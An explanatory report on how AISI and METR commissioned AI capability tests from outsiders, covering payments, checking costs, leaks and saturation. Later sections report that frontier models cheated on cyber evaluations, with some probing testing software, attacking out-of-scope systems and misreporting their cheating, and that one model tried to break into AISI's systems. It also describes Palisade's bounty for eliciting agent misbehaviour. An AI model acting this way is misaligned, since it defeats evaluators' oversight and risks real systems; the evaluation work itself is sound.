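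METR paid for early-stage work as well as finished tasks. It offered $200 for a good specification and $20 for an idea that it turned into a full specification (paid as a 10% chance of $200). AISI did not pay applicants to write their designs. For a finished task, METR eventually paid $300 for each hour that a professional would need to complete it, with a bonus of up to 50% for especially good tasks.

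METR had paid out more than $100,000 by November 2024, according to the *Introduction* to its guide for developers. At the basic rate, that would buy about 33 ten-hour tasks. METR used some of this outside work in its best-known study, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. At least one of the study's 170 tasks came from an outside developer, but it is unclear how many of the others did.

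That developer describes problems with the arrangement in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (HCAST is one of METR's task collections). Developers had to find their own testers, and both earned more if the tester reported more hours. The developer says both were honest, but was uneasy about the incentive. METR's data listed the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at ten. Even so, METR's main result barely changed when the developer removed every task whose length METR had only estimated.

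AISI paid by development time, which may also have tempted people to exaggerate how long their tests took to build. That would have wasted money, but exaggerating how long a test takes to complete does more damage because it also distorts what a model's score means.

Outside work is also harder to keep secret. METR told developers not to post about their tasks online or use AI assistants that might train on them, but it had no reliable way to check. One developer points out that someone could reuse an idea elsewhere or publish a solution without METR knowing. AISI would have had the same problem, since the person who wrote a test still knows its contents after handing it over. There is no evidence that leaks seriously distorted METR's results, but a leak would be hard to detect.

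Outsiders may also know too little about the threats. The student who wrote *Getting started with model evaluations* was mainly interested in deception, which AISI hadn't asked for. METR partly avoided this problem by asking for tests of general ability. It argued that ruling out a few specific threats doesn't show that an agent is safe if the agent can do many kinds of expert project lasting several days. It also preferred ordinary tasks, such as getting a program to run on a particular server, to elaborate scenarios about blackmail or escape. AISI allowed ordinary tasks too, because its definition of dangerous capabilities evaluations included tests of the basic skills that dangerous actions require. But it would still have needed its own experts to judge what success on such a test meant for a particular threat.

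METR stopped taking new submissions on 18 November 2024, 13 days after AISI launched its bounty. *Pausing the Bounty* gave no reason, but invited people who wanted to build tasks to do contract work. METR had always seen the bounty partly as a way to find staff, and offered to speed good contributors through hiring. It may have found the people it needed, or decided that work from strangers took too much effort to check. Either way, METR moved from an open call to paying people it had chosen, much as AISI did with its later contracts.

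### The cost of checking submissions

A buyer who pays only for accepted work avoids paying for bad tests but still has to review them. METR described quality assurance as the main difficulty in assessing tasks. According to METR's *Quality Assurance*, first versions often have bugs, such as missing files that make a task impossible or a loophole that lets the agent cheat. METR therefore usually required a skilled person who hadn't written the task to do a test run. In its standard, AISI asked for a log of a successful attempt, which could come from a model.

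Human testing is expensive. A METR researcher, replying to the developer's post, said METR had spent over $150,000 on having people attempt tasks to measure how long they took. That is more than the roughly $100,000 METR had reported paying in bounties, although the bounty total may have grown later. The researcher said METR had made close to the minimum number of tasks it needed, because good ones cost so much to create.

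Palisade found a cheaper way to screen submissions for its Misalignment Bounty, which paid for examples of AI agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. The bounty ran for five weeks in August and September 2025. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) reports 295 submissions and nine awards, a success rate of 3%. The prizes ranged from $250 to $1,000 and totaled $3,750.

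Each entrant sent a prompt, a description and a self-contained computing environment. Palisade ran an agent based on OpenAI's o3 model in that environment, then had another AI model search the logs for real misbehaviour. Palisade's staff looked at all the examples before choosing the winners. If they spent half an hour on each, the reading alone would have taken about 148 hours, or nearly four working weeks. At any normal salary, their time would probably have cost more than the prizes.

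Entrants could keep adjusting a submission until the agent misbehaved, so the results don't show how often agents misbehave unprompted. Palisade did not try different wordings to find out what caused the behaviour.

The 3% figure is a poor guide to how many of AISI's applicants would have succeeded. Palisade was choosing the most compelling examples, judged partly on whether they could go viral, whereas AISI could accept any number of useful tests. But one striking example was enough for Palisade, while a capability test has to give a meaningful score for every model tested, which requires much more checking.

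### How long a test stays useful

AISI hoped its new tests would last 12 to 24 months before models saturated them. For tests delivered in March 2025, that means until between March 2026 and March 2027. Nobody has published how long the bounty's tests lasted, but AISI's other results suggest that the target was very hard to meet.

By mid-2025, the best models had a success rate above 40% on AISI's hour-long software tasks. On its self-replication tests, which are closer to what the bounty asked for, the success rate rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, so a test of this kind that looked nearly impossible when AISI began work could have been more than half solved two years later.

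AI progress on cyber tasks then sped up. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and two new models soon beat that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If a developer designs tasks eight times as long as those current models can complete, models will need three doublings to catch up, which would take 24 months at the older rate and about 14 at the newer one.

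Even AISI's own experts have badly misjudged how long a test would last. AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated company networks for models to break into. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one, and by May a newer version had completed both ranges then in use, according to AISI. AISI then built harder ones with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

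Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that experts took five months to build the cyber range, and that models solved it the first time AISI tested them on it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the range to remain unsolved "for a lot longer".

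AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. The simulated company also had no security team, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). These details matter for judging the danger to real companies, but they don't make the range more useful for comparing the two models.

The range did measure one large jump in ability. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt. But if the next model also succeeds every time, the success rate won't show how much better it is than GPT-6.2 Astra.

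An evaluation bought from outsiders loses value in the same way. Suppose AISI pays £17,000 for one, including computing costs, and tests 16 models a year, as it did in its first year. The evaluation costs about £530 per model if it stays useful for two years, and about £2,100 if it stays useful for only six months. The higher cost is still affordable, but AISI would also have to find, review and install a replacement four times as often.

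A saturated test can still be useful for weaker models. In July 2026, AISI found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had about the same cyber skills as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A test that the best closed models have just saturated could therefore stay useful for testing open ones for roughly another four to seven months.

METR had the same problem with a much larger collection. In January, METR (2026) reported expanding its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubling the number that take people at least eight hours, to 31. The next month, METR (2026) described the new suite as nearly saturated. Longer tasks would help, but they are harder to check. METR had measured how long people take on only five of the 31 long tasks.

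### Checks after delivery

A test can also stop working properly when run on a new model, even if nobody has changed the code. In its analysis of 6,390 hacking attempts, AISI found that faults varied by model. Besides the model that kept typing refusals into the answer tool, three tended to give up partway through and ask the user for help or tell the user what to do. The newest models from both developers rarely did this. A bounty developer who checked only one well-behaved model's logs would have missed these problems.

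AISI first noticed the faults by reading a sample of transcripts, then used automatic searches to see how common they were. Each task produced 90 transcripts, from ten attempts by each of nine models, and many were longer than 10,000 words. If the bounty had bought 135 evaluations with one task each, testing them the same way would have produced over 12,000 transcripts.

Cheating makes these checks more important. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had checked sometimes tried to cheat on its cyber tests. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't part of the task or probed the testing software for the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the number of models as five and the cheating rate for one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, as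 14.1%.

Asking the models about their cheating was not a reliable check, because they didn't consistently report it and described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI uses another AI model to look for cheating, and its staff review transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation it publishes. It says this extra work delays its results.

In one case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. The main danger of a broken task in 2024 was a misleading score of zero, but by 2026 it could also become a security problem. This is a good reason to keep checking old tests from outside developers who no longer have any duty to maintain them.

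### Sharing the work in public

AISI can also use outsiders' work through Inspect Evals, its public collection, which it started with dozens of evaluations. Anyone can run these tests, so outsiders can find faults and suggest fixes as well as contribute new tests. Zhu and colleagues were able to find the scoring errors in τ-bench and WebArena because those benchmarks were public. Outsiders can't check the tests in AISI's private collection this way.

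The drawback of public tests is that models may be trained on them and their answers. A detailed public test of a dangerous skill could also help someone train a model in that skill. An open collection is therefore better suited to testing ordinary skills, such as coding, than the most sensitive threats. AISI can use a small private set to check whether memorised answers are inflating scores on public tests, as it did with its ten private hacking puzzles in May 2024.
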